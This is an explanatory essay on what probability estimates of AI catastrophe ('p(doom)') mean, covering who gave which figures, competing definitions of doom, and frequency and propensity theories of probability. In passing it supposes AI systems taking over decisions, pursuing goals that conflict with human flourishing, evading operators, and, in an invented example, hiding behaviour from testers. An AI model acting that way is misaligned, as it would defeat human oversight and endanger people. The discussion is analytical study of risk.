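# What a probability of AI catastrophe means

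## The numbers people give and the event they refer to

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the probability a person gives to artificial intelligence (AI) causing a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Most people who use the term mean human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, and "AI catastrophe" refers to either. No such event has happened, and extinction could happen only once. The percentages people give in interviews, social media posts and surveys of AI researchers range from below 1% to above 99%.

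Tim Tyler, a programmer, probably coined the term "p(doom)" in May 2009, in a comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI. He was a sceptic who wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and he suspected that doom sells. He did not have AI in particular in mind, since his examples were Al Gore and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*. According to L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky then spread the term. For years it remained what Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* calls an inside joke. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn of the dangers. Interest rose again in September 2026 after a warning from inside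 the AI company Anthropic, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The September warning began when Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes the sharpest human minds. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its builders intend. He replied that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that current models pose a low risk and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, according to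 International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. A colleague, Samuel Marks, gave no number but referred to a wider event, extinction "or similarly bad outcomes".

A month later, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, gave a much higher figure. Asked whether humans might not be around in ten years, he put the probability at more than 50%, according to Business Today's *'AI could end humanity in...'*. The table lists these two figures with other recent ones.

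| Speaker | Date | Figure | Event, as far as the speaker defined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | October 2026 | over 50% | No humans in ten years' time |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | October 2026 | 50% | Doom, provided someone builds superintelligence |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | October 2026 | 5–50% | Depends on the definition; takes in all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role |
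| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | August 2025 | 12% | Doom, with no date; he put extinction by 2050 at 9% or more |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans within the next decade |
| The founder of the speech-synthesis site 15.ai | September 2026 | under 1% | AI makes humans extinct by 2100 |

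Lists of this kind circulate widely, often without the last column. A reader then sees the physicist Max Tegmark at over 90% and Anthropic's co-founder Benjamin Mann at 0–10%, both from 2025, and can't tell whether they were answering the same question. Some critics take the number mainly as a sign of belonging to a group that worries about AI. Harford (2026) recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* that Hinton told the BBC 10% was "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

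Even a figure with a clear event attached can be misreported. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quotes Hubinger's post accurately, but a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", about six years before his deadline. The error may come from Coxon, who had spoken of the end of the decade. Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that Hubinger said under 10%, and L'Express attributes the 10% to Coxon.

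### What counts as doom

The most common problem is that people give a probability without a deadline. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some meanings of the term: AI kills us within five to ten years, AI kills us within 80 to 200 years, or we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across the board) or superintelligence. The AGI and superintelligence versions are conditional on someone building the technology. A person who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but doubts that anybody will build it, can give a very high conditional probability and a low probability that AI kills us by a given date. King's footnotes add that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means AI killing us at any time ever, and that some people also use the term for nuclear war and climate change.

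People also differ on what counts as a catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish the death of every human from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in material comfort but have lost any say over where civilisation is going and any realistic way of regaining it. They give no probabilities for these outcomes because they think each needs its own argument. *Taboo P(doom)* objects that "doom" covers both everyone dying and a future in which everyone born lives a very good life but humanity misses 99.99% of the value it might have achieved.

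In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves starts with plain extinction and revises the definition in two ways. Every species dies out eventually, so she counts only premature extinction as a catastrophe. The end of *Homo sapiens* might not be a catastrophe either if some successor had our intelligence and capacity for feeling, so she refers instead to intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. If AI killed every human but left a thriving sentient civilisation behind, that would count as Hubinger's event but not as Greaves's.

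Counting only extinction also leaves out outcomes that many people consider bad, such as a world dictatorship that advanced technology makes permanent. The usual remedy, which Greaves finds in the work of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, is to count any event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. She objects that the result depends on what "potential" means. If it means the best future still possible, then a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling has destroyed no potential, because the good future remains possible. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently removes a large part of the expected value of humanity's future, which is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. By that test the dictatorship is a catastrophe from the day it begins. A test based only on the value actually lost would count it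 only if it lasted. She doesn't fix how large the lost part must be, and considers both 90% and 50% reasonable. Two forecasters who agreed about everything AI will do could still report different probabilities because they chose different thresholds.

Estimates also differ in which causes they count. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), specifies that he means extinction by AI, not extinction in general. He reckons that cutting the probability by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, which holds only if the event kills everyone now alive. Harford reports a project, with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock among its members, in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5%. Among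 AI causes, some people count only systems that escape control, and others include humans who use obedient systems to do terrible things. In the review *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, the reviewer's p(doom) of 2.6% covers misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. It excludes a larger risk, which he puts at about 8%, that AI brings extinction or permanent disempowerment in the near future by other routes.

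### One person, several numbers

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, shows how far the event alone can move the figure. In March 2023 Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed him at 10–20%. Weeks later he spoke of perhaps a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, in words that Futurism's *AI Caramba* reported. He then published a list to clear up the confusion, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces:

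- An AI takeover: 22%. Of this, 15 points are for systems that humans build and 7 for still smarter systems that those systems build later.
- Most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete: 20%. Takeover accounts for 11 points and other causes, such as more destructive war, for 9.
- Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years: 46%. This adds the 22 for takeover, the 9 for deaths without takeover, and 15 for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or driving ourselves crazy.

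The sums are right, and the three figures do not conflict. A headline writer could honestly give his p(doom) as 20% or 46%. His 50/50 figure is close to the 46%, though an interview audience would probably have taken "doom" to mean death.

The same list illustrates the rules that any probability must follow. Christiano said that nearly all of his takeover probability falls within the ten years, so treating his first two lines as covering the same period introduces little error. We can then divide 100 points of confidence as follows.

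| | Most humans die | Most humans survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| No takeover | 9 | 69 | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Probabilities follow a few rules, or axioms. No probability is below 0. Something certain to happen has probability 1, or 100%. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The probability of no takeover is therefore 100 − 22 = 78%. The probability of takeover or mass death is 22 + 20 − 11 = 31%, because adding 22% and 20% counts the 11 points that belong to both events twice.

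An event is always at least as probable as any narrower event it includes, so some disagreements can't be explained by differing definitions. AI killing everyone by 2036 is one way for AI to kill at least a billion people by 2050, so nobody can consistently give the first more than 10% and the second less than 5%. Hubinger and the AI forecasters Harford describes therefore disagree about more than definitions. Astral Codex Ten put Aaronson's estimate at 2% in 2023, and his 5–50% of October 2026 covers a very broad event, so he could have changed his mind, answered a different question, or both.

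A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition of another. To find it, keep only the part of the table where the supposition holds and take the share of it that remains:

P(most die, given takeover) = P(both) / P(takeover) = 11/22 = 50%.

The reverse conditional probability, P(takeover, given that most die), is 11/20 = 55%. The two are close here, but in general they need not be. Buterin gives at least 9% to extinction by 2050 and 12% to doom of any sort, which implies at least a 75% chance of extinction by 2050 if doom happens at all. The corresponding figure for Christiano, the probability of mass death given an irreversibly spoiled future, is 20/46, or about 43%. Someone who accepts Irving's 50% for doom if superintelligence is built, and thinks it 60% likely that anyone ever builds it, has to give doom 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, plus whatever they allow for doom without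 superintelligence.

Odds express a probability as the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not. A 22% probability of takeover means odds of 22 to 78, and a 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9.

Bayes' theorem connects the two conditional probabilities above. Writing T for takeover and D for most humans dying,

P(T given D) = P(D given T) × P(T) / P(D) = 0.50 × 0.22 / 0.20 = 0.55.

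A probability is mainly useful for learning from evidence, and odds make that calculation easier. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In an invented example, a laboratory catches a model hiding its behaviour from testers, and someone with Christiano's 22% thinks this is twice as likely if a takeover is coming as if it is not. The odds go from 22:78 to 44:78, and the probability rises to 44/122, or about 36%. Someone who started at 1% and read the evidence the same way would end at about 2%, so both people can reason correctly and still be far apart.

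### Four readings of "10%"

Any quantity that adds up in the right way satisfies the axioms, so they don't settle what a probability measures. Philosophers have proposed several answers. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday, and the Cosmos Institute essay contrasts his figure with p(doom) because anyone could repeat his count. President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of ending in all-out nuclear war wasn't based on such a count. Greaves suggests that it could still describe a real chance that belonged to the political situation. She also discusses probability as how confident a person is, and as how strongly the evidence supports a claim, regardless of what anyone thinks. According to the introductory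 entry *What is "p(doom)"?*, people who state a p(doom) mean it as a subjective probability, which is how confident they are.

| Reading | What "10%" would say about AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Of the cases relevantly like ours, one in ten ends in AI catastrophe. |
| Chance | The world as it now stands has a one-in-ten tendency to produce AI catastrophe, whether or not anybody knows it. |
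| Degree of belief (credence) | The speaker is as confident of AI catastrophe as of drawing the single red ball from an urn of ten. |
| Evidential support | The evidence we have supports AI catastrophe to degree 0.1, whatever the speaker or anyone else believes. |

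## The frequency view: no repeated cases, no probability

On the frequency reading, every probability is a share of counted cases, like John Graunt's figure for how many London children died before age six. A probability of AI catastrophe then has no basis, because there are no cases to count.

The mathematician Richard von Mises held a strict form of this view. In his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, he treated probability theory as a description of mass phenomena, such as games of chance or a trait that recurs in a large population. He refused to use it to say how probable it is that Napoleon was a real person rather than a solar myth, because that question concerns an isolated fact that belongs to no series of similar observations.

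His basic notion is the collective (*Kollektiv*), an endless sequence of observations that meets two conditions. First, the share of observations with a given result must settle towards a fixed value, its limit, as more observations are counted. Second, no rule that picks places in the sequence by looking only at earlier results may change that limit. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on fails the second condition, because the share of ones settles at a half but a gambler who bet on a one at every second place would never lose. Von Mises took the second condition from experience with games of chance, where gambling systems don't work.

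For von Mises, the probability of a result is the limit of its share in a collective as the collective grows. In one of his examples, the collective is a large group of healthy 40-year-old men, and the share who reach their 41st birthday gives the probability of surviving the year in that group. No man in the group has a probability of his own, and the same man can belong to several collectives with different probabilities. Von Mises answered the objection that real sequences always end by saying that real lines end too, and geometry still works well with infinite ones.

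On this view, calculation only derives new frequencies from known ones. If a player wins 60% of single games, von Mises's rules imply that the player wins 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%, of best-of-three sets. When someone multiplies the probability that anyone builds superintelligence by the probability of doom if they do, neither factor comes from a collective, so von Mises would not have accepted the product as a probability.

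Von Mises did not want to ban the everyday word "probability". He pointed out that people use "energy" in ways that have nothing to do with physics, and that this does not undermine the physicist's definition. By that standard, Hubinger's "more than 10%" is an everyday statement about what is likely, and expressing it as a percentage doesn't bring it under von Mises's theory. The position still has defenders. Yap (2022), writing for teachers of statistics, repeats von Mises's maxim, "first the collective, then the probability", and applies it to unique events that don't fit into any sensible collective.

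### Actual and hypothetical frequencies

Finite frequentism, the simplest frequency theory, defines the probability of an attribute in a group as the share of the group's actual members that have it. The theory is attractive because anyone can check the number and because it relies only on things that happened, not on endless sequences. The philosopher Alan Hájek gave fifteen arguments against it in *“Mises redux” — Redux* (1996).

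If someone tosses a coin once and then melts it, the share of heads is either 0 or 1. Finite frequentism therefore makes the probability of heads 0 or 1, even if the coin was fair. If humanity builds superintelligence once, the probability of catastrophe will likewise turn out to be 0 or 1. Soares's 50% and Hubinger's 10% would then both be wrong whatever happens, because the true figure could not lie between 0 and 1.

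On this theory, a coin that nobody ever tosses has no probability of heads, because there are no tosses to count. Hájek finds that odd, since a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter. The result is worse for AI. If governments stopped all work on superintelligence because they thought it would probably kill everyone, there would be no cases to count, and the theory would imply that the risk they had avoided never existed.

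The theory also treats a lucky result as the true probability. A fair coin can land heads 60 times in 100 tosses, which most people would call a little unusual. If those tosses are the whole group, a finite frequentist has to say that the probability of heads was 0.6. Frequencies are good evidence about probabilities, but Hájek argues that they can't be the same thing, because then the evidence could never mislead.

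Hypothetical frequentism avoids these results by defining probability with cases that never occur. The probability of heads is the limit that the share of heads would approach if the tossing went on for ever. Hájek later gave fifteen arguments against this version too. One is that there is no fact about what the endless sequence would look like. A fair coin could land heads every time, or the share of heads could never settle. The theory can't rely on the claim that the share would almost certainly settle at a half, because "almost certainly" is itself a probability, which the theory was meant to explain.

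The frequency also depends on the order in which the cases are listed. Suppose an endless sequence of coin tosses alternates between heads and tails, so that half the results are heads. We could list the same tosses as two heads, then one tail, over and over. Neither heads nor tails would run out, and every toss would still appear exactly once, but two-thirds of the results would now be heads. Coin tosses at least happen in some order in time, whereas imaginary Earths that each build superintelligence have no order, so the same endless set of them could give any frequency of catastrophe, depending on how we listed them.

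It is also hard to say what those Earths share with ours. If they match it in every detail, and the details settle the outcome, they all end the same way and the frequency is again 0 or 1. If they differ, someone has to decide what may vary, such as the companies involved or how much time they have. Steeger (2024), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, defends part of the theory. He grants that Hájek's arguments count against treating the endless sequence as a separate, idealised model of the real one, but not against treating it as an inexact description of something real. That seems right for coins and for 40-year-old men, where the limit can inexactly describe a long actual record, but AI catastrophe has no such record.

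### The choice of a reference class

Even with plenty of records, a frequentist has to decide which past cases to use when calculating a frequency for a new one. The chosen set is called a reference class. Insurers pricing a driver's risk can use all drivers in the same city, or only those of the same age with the same kind of car, and the frequency changes with the choice. People in a narrower class resemble the driver more closely, but there are fewer of them. The narrowest class contains only the driver, and one person is too few to give a useful frequency.

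People who look for a reference class for AI catastrophe usually propose extinct animals, economic transformations or industrial accidents. Nearly every species that has ever lived is extinct, but they mostly died out over millions of years and for reasons such as a change of climate. A forecaster who narrows the class to species that met a more intelligent competitor gets a more alarming class, but has already assumed that AI will be that kind of competitor. The class of economic transformations has perhaps two members, the invention of farming and the industrial revolution, and humanity survived both. Industrial accidents are numerous and well recorded, but none has killed more than a tiny fraction of the world's population, so the count of accidents that caused extinction is zero. Anyone alive to make that count would get zero, however dangerous the technology.

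The three classes suggest probabilities from zero to near certainty, and more counting wouldn't tell us which class to use. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every informative account of probability has its own form of this problem, though philosophers have traditionally treated it as a defect of the frequency view in particular. If probability is a tendency in the world, we have to say which features of a situation must recur for it to count as the same situation. If probability is support from evidence, it depends on what we count as evidence and how we describe it. If probability is only a person's degree of belief, the problem doesn't arise as long as any coherent degree of belief is as good as another. Hájek calls accounts like that "no-theory" theories because they give no reason to let a probability guide what we do. If we add a rule, such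 as keeping beliefs in line with known frequencies, we again have to decide which frequencies to use.

Hájek thinks half of the problem can be dissolved. He says every probability is conditional on some description of the case, so an event has no single probability, and the different figures for one driver are answers to different questions. On that account, a p(doom) is incomplete until the speaker states its conditions, such as a race between companies or a treaty that slows them down. The other half of the problem remains, because a person who fits many descriptions and has a figure for each still doesn't know which one to act on.

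Later work mostly confirms that no general method removes this difficulty. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies to a proposal that doctors should read a patient's probability as a degree of belief. He objects that doctors would still have to decide which objective considerations bear on the patient. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, are more hopeful about systems that make predictions for very many people, because statistical tools can reduce the problem efficiently at that scale. They add that such tools cannot solve it for one individual. The same limit applies to a forecast of human extinction, which concerns only one case.

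### Whether a guess can justify a policy

The best-known sceptical argument about p(doom) comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments using forecasts of AI extinction to restrict people. They say they have no objection in principle to probabilities for unique events, or to such forecasts as an academic exercise or a help to private companies. Their argument therefore does not depend on the frequency theory, although people often take it that way.

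The argument begins with a claim about political legitimacy. A government owes its citizens reasons for its policies, unlike a tipster giving odds on the Kentucky Derby, whom people can ignore. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and explanation matters more when a policy is expensive and burdens some people more than others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, which would hurt the people who build on such models.

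They then consider how a forecaster might convince a sceptic. The most common way is induction from past cases, but they find no usable reference class for human extinction from AI. They say the usefulness of past cases is a matter of degree. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin, and insurers can tolerate estimates of accident risk that vary by about 20% depending on the data chosen. Political events are harder to forecast this way, but a forecaster asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could still look at failed negotiations or at states that had left treaties. Extinction from AI is so much further from any precedent that animal extinctions and past accidents are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

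A forecaster without past cases can sometimes rely on theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and the relation between size and frequency lets them estimate how often large ones happen. Nuclear test data and some physics indicate how large an impact must be to throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the resulting probability because it concerns a purely physical system. Attempts to make similar estimates for AI start from guesses about how much computation the human brain performs, and don't address whether AI can be controlled. Counts of smaller incidents in which AI systems evade their operators might one day support an estimate for AI catastrophe, but only with an accepted theory of how small failures relate to large ones.

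Without past cases or a theory, Narayanan and Kapoor say, forecasters have only judgement. They examined the forecasting exercise they considered the most careful, a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction by AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the lowest quarter of superforecasters gave figures close to zero. The forecasters' written reasons contained few quantitative models and much speculation, for instance that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, from a calculation of how rarely extreme events test a forecaster, that track records cannot show whom to trust.

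The width of the range may matter less than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Taken literally, even the superforecasters' 0.38% means about 30 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, so either median would make the risk a priority for a government that multiplied probabilities by lives. Narayanan and Kapoor object so strongly because a made-up number in such a calculation can justify almost any restriction. More often, they think, officials skip the calculation and turn the numbers back into impressions. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, a figure they consider about a thousand times too high for the label.

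Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Few participants in the tournament changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarises a follow-up that brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk. Much of their disagreement stemmed from broader differences in worldview. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that there are reasons why people might underestimate the risk, but leave them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit freedom.

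### The case for numbers on unique events

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has defended probabilities for one-off events several times. In his post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he points out that almost everyone accepts the sentence "humans probably won't land on Mars before 2050". Reaching Pluto by then is less likely, and reaching the Andromeda galaxy is less likely still. He argues that a scale of 100 steps distinguishes these cases better than phrases such as "very unlikely".

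His main example is Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who win contests and sell their services. Suppose that they put the probability of Joe Biden's impeachment at 17%. Biden would be impeached or not, once, in circumstances that nobody could repeat. Yet 17% has properties that 38% lacks:

- Of the things to which the team gives 17%, about 17% happen.
- Other good forecasters, working separately, arrive at figures close to it.
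- It rises and falls with the news by amounts that most people find reasonable.
- An oil trader who relied on it would do better over the years than one who used some other number.

Alexander sees no reason not to call this the chance of impeachment. If someone insists that it isn't really a probability, he offers to call it a "shmrobability" and asks only that people treat it exactly like a probability. He puts the shmrobability that AI destroys all humans before 2100 at 20%.

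This is a good answer to von Mises's refusal to deal with single events, though it concedes more to him than Alexander admits. The number 17% is special because the team gave it as the answer to a long series of questions, and that series is something like a collective. The oil trader also profits only over the long run. Alexander lacks most of these advantages when he estimates the chance of extinction. Nobody can check his 20% against a series of extinctions, and skilled people in the tournament argued for months without converging. He can still revise the figure in response to news and use it to tell other people fairly precisely what he thinks. He accepts that forecasters hold probabilities about AI less firmly than those about impeachment, but insists that they aren't reasoning from nothing, since most technologies have not destroyed the world and AI seems more likely to do so than a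 new kitchen tool.

Narayanan and Kapoor link to Alexander's essay, which was not a reply to them, and largely agree with it. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus but was speaking for herself, did reply to them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that words mislead more than numbers do. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what phrases of likelihood meant to them, their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves rely on such words when they discuss whether the risk is "negligible".

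Hickman illustrates the use of numbers with a sceptic, who puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at one in a million, and a worrier, who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% probability, moves to one in a thousand. The worrier, who had given it 80%, moves to 10.2%. The size of each change shows how much the attack surprised them. Hickman calls the sceptic's change tenfold, but it is a thousandfold, and it makes the sceptic's figures inconsistent. They imply a probability of 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, that the attack happens and catastrophe follows, which is ten times the probability the sceptic first gave to catastrophe by any route. A true tenfold rise, to one in 100,000, would have been consistent. The mistake gives some support to her case for using numbers, because nobody could have found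 it if she had written "very unlikely" and "a bit less unlikely".

Hickman also denies that forecasters need a clear reference class. Nations have used nuclear weapons in only one war, and the nuclear policy scholar James Acton compares forecasting their next use to forecasting a modern US election from results before 1804. Acton still thinks it is worth trying, because it makes people ask which events would raise the risk. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were predicting that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. But states have invaded one another many times, and the question was settled within three months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for events like this.

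Her argument about reputation bears more directly on AI. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, we have less reason to believe their assurance that the danger is hype. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI milestones, since skill in predicting one milestone is evidence of skill in predicting the next. But the risk depends on whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether people could then control it. A good record on milestones is some guide to the first question but very little to the second.

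### What is left of the objection

Von Mises's view correctly implies that p(doom) is not based on a frequency. That doesn't make the number meaningless, and Narayanan and Kapoor never said it did. They claim that forecasters have not demonstrated skill at this question. The replies from Alexander and Hickman don't refute this, because their examples, about impeachment and Ukraine, rely on the kind of question that people ask often and can settle.

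Their policy advice is less well supported. They want governments to adopt measures that work across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development as likely to increase the risk. Hickman asks how large that increase would be and what range of estimates they mean. Their claim about restrictions is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event, with no more of a reference class than the forecasts they reject. A reader commented under the essay that a policy should also work if the risk is high. Placing the burden of proof on those who would restrict freedom is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. Governments sometimes have to act before anyone can show how large a risk is, as Kennedy did when he ordered a naval blockade of Cuba with only a guess about the chance of nuclear war.

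He also had reasons that he could explain to the public, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to ask for such reasons. Alexander comes close to agreeing. He says that quoting Yoshua Bengio's 20% points people to Bengio's arguments, just as saying "climatologists believe global warming is real" points them to the work of climatologists. The comparison makes p(doom) seem better supported than it is, since climatologists have temperature records and physical models that outsiders can test. Bengio's 20% is a reason for a legislator to read Bengio, but if the legislator then votes to restrict open models, the people who lose by it are entitled to hear Bengio's arguments, not just his estimate.

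## The chance view: whether AI catastrophe has a true probability

People often talk as if a p(doom) were an estimate of a true value, so that one person's figure could be closer to the truth than another's. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) make this assumption explicit in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where they decline to predict the risk because of the "immense uncertainty with regard to the true p(doom)". A true p(doom) exists only if AI catastrophe has a chance in the philosophers' sense, a probability that is a feature of the world and doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

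Growiec and Prettner count both human extinction and permanent disempowerment as doom, and they build its probability from four others:

- p1: transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a chosen period.
- p2: if it arrives, it takes over the important decisions.
- p3: if it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing.
- p4: if its goals were good at the start, it fails to correct them when circumstances change.

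Doom can come from bad goals or from good goals that later go wrong, so

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4.

If all four are 0.5, this gives 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner offer such figures only as illustrations. They get 20% with arrival certain, p2 and p3 at 0.3 and p4 at 0.5. The formula helps to find where two people disagree, but it doesn't explain what would make either of them right. If p(doom) has a true value, the four numbers used to calculate it presumably do too.

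### Probability as a physical tendency

In 1959 the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a probability is a propensity, a physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability* (Eagle, 2004) retells one of his examples. Someone throws a loaded die, which lands six a quarter of the time, in a long series of throws, and once or twice throws a fair die instead. The frequency of sixes in the series is very close to a quarter, so a frequentist has to say that the fair die had a probability of a quarter of landing six, when the obvious answer is a sixth. Popper concluded that the probability depends on the conditions that generate each throw, including the die, how someone throws it and the surface it lands on.

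Treating chance as a tendency avoids some of Hájek's objections to the frequency view, since a coin has its tendency even if someone tosses it only once or never. Superintelligence could likewise be dangerous even if nobody ever built it.

Popper's paper contained hints of more than one theory. Donald Gillies has developed the long-run version, in which a propensity is the tendency of repeatable conditions to produce a certain frequency if repeated many times. This version helps little with AI catastrophe, because nobody can say which conditions we should imagine repeating. Gillies himself thinks many single events have no fully objective probability, except perhaps in games of chance. In the single-case version, the tendency belongs to one actual situation, which Popper seems to have taken to be the state of the entire universe at the time. Only a single-case propensity could make Hubinger's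 "more than 10%" a true or false statement about the world in September 2026.

### Humphreys' paradox

Single-case propensities seem to break the rules of probability. The philosopher Paul Humphreys discovered the difficulty, and Humphreys, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, introduces it with a case of influenza. A man may meet a carrier on Monday and fall ill on Thursday. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on Sunday he has a 0.5 propensity to meet the carrier, that meeting the carrier would give him a 0.2 propensity to fall ill, and that he can't catch the disease from anyone else. His propensity to fall ill is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and by Bayes' theorem

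P(met the carrier, given that he falls ill) = 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1.

This inference is correct, because if he is ill he must have met the carrier. But Thursday's illness can't strengthen Sunday's propensity for a meeting on Monday, so that propensity should be 0.5 whether or not he later falls ill, which contradicts the inferred value of 1.

The philosophers David Miller and Christopher McCurdy reply that the conditional propensity belongs to the world as it is on Sunday. It is that world's tendency to develop into one where the man has met the carrier, given that it develops into one where he falls ill. This propensity is 1, because he can fall ill only by meeting the carrier. Humphreys objects that this saves probability theory by giving up what was distinctive about a propensity, that it is a disposition to bring something about. He concludes that propensities aren't standard probabilities.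 Suárez, in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, finds a variant of the paradox in Gillies's long-run theory as well. In *Propensities and pragmatism*, Suárez keeps propensities but denies that they are probabilities.

The paradox affects Growiec and Prettner's formula. Their p3 is the probability that an AI has bad goals given that it takes over. An AI mostly acquires its goals in training, before any takeover, so p3 conditions an earlier event on a later one, like the propensity to have met the carrier. A takeover may be evidence about the AI's goals, but it can't have influenced them. Someone who believes in single-case tendencies would have to accept Miller and McCurdy's reply or reorder the formula to use the probability that the AI has bad goals, followed by the probability that an AI with such goals takes over.

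### Eagle's other objections

Eagle also asks how anyone could measure a propensity. A die could produce the same share of sixes with a different propensity to land six on a single roll, and two worlds could match in every event but differ in their propensities. Popper compared propensities to forces, which we also know only by their effects. Eagle answers that we can measure a force by how much it accelerates a known mass, whereas any run of results is compatible with any propensity.

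Popper's followers hoped to avoid the reference class problem by including everything relevant in the set-up. If the set-up is the state of the whole universe, each event does have a single correct class, but the event is its only member. Eagle, following the philosopher Colin Howson, argues that nobody can then learn about one event from another, because learning from similar cases means holding some features fixed and ignoring the rest. We know roughly which features to hold fixed for dice, but people disagree about whether the behaviour of today's AI models is a guide to the behaviour of superintelligence, and a propensity theory offers no way of deciding.

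Eagle admits that he has no decisive argument against someone who simply insists that propensities are a basic feature of the world. He compares this to explaining why a drug puts people to sleep by citing its "dormitive virtue", which only renames the effect. Saying that the world has a one-in-ten tendency towards AI catastrophe may be a similar renaming. It also does not explain why such a tendency should affect how worried anyone is.

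### The Principal Principle

The philosopher David Lewis thought that nothing deserves the name of chance unless knowing it would constrain what a reasonable person believes. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, from 1980, he expressed the connection as the Principal Principle. Cr stands for a reasonable person's credence and the upright line for "given that":

Cr(A | the chance of A is x) = x.

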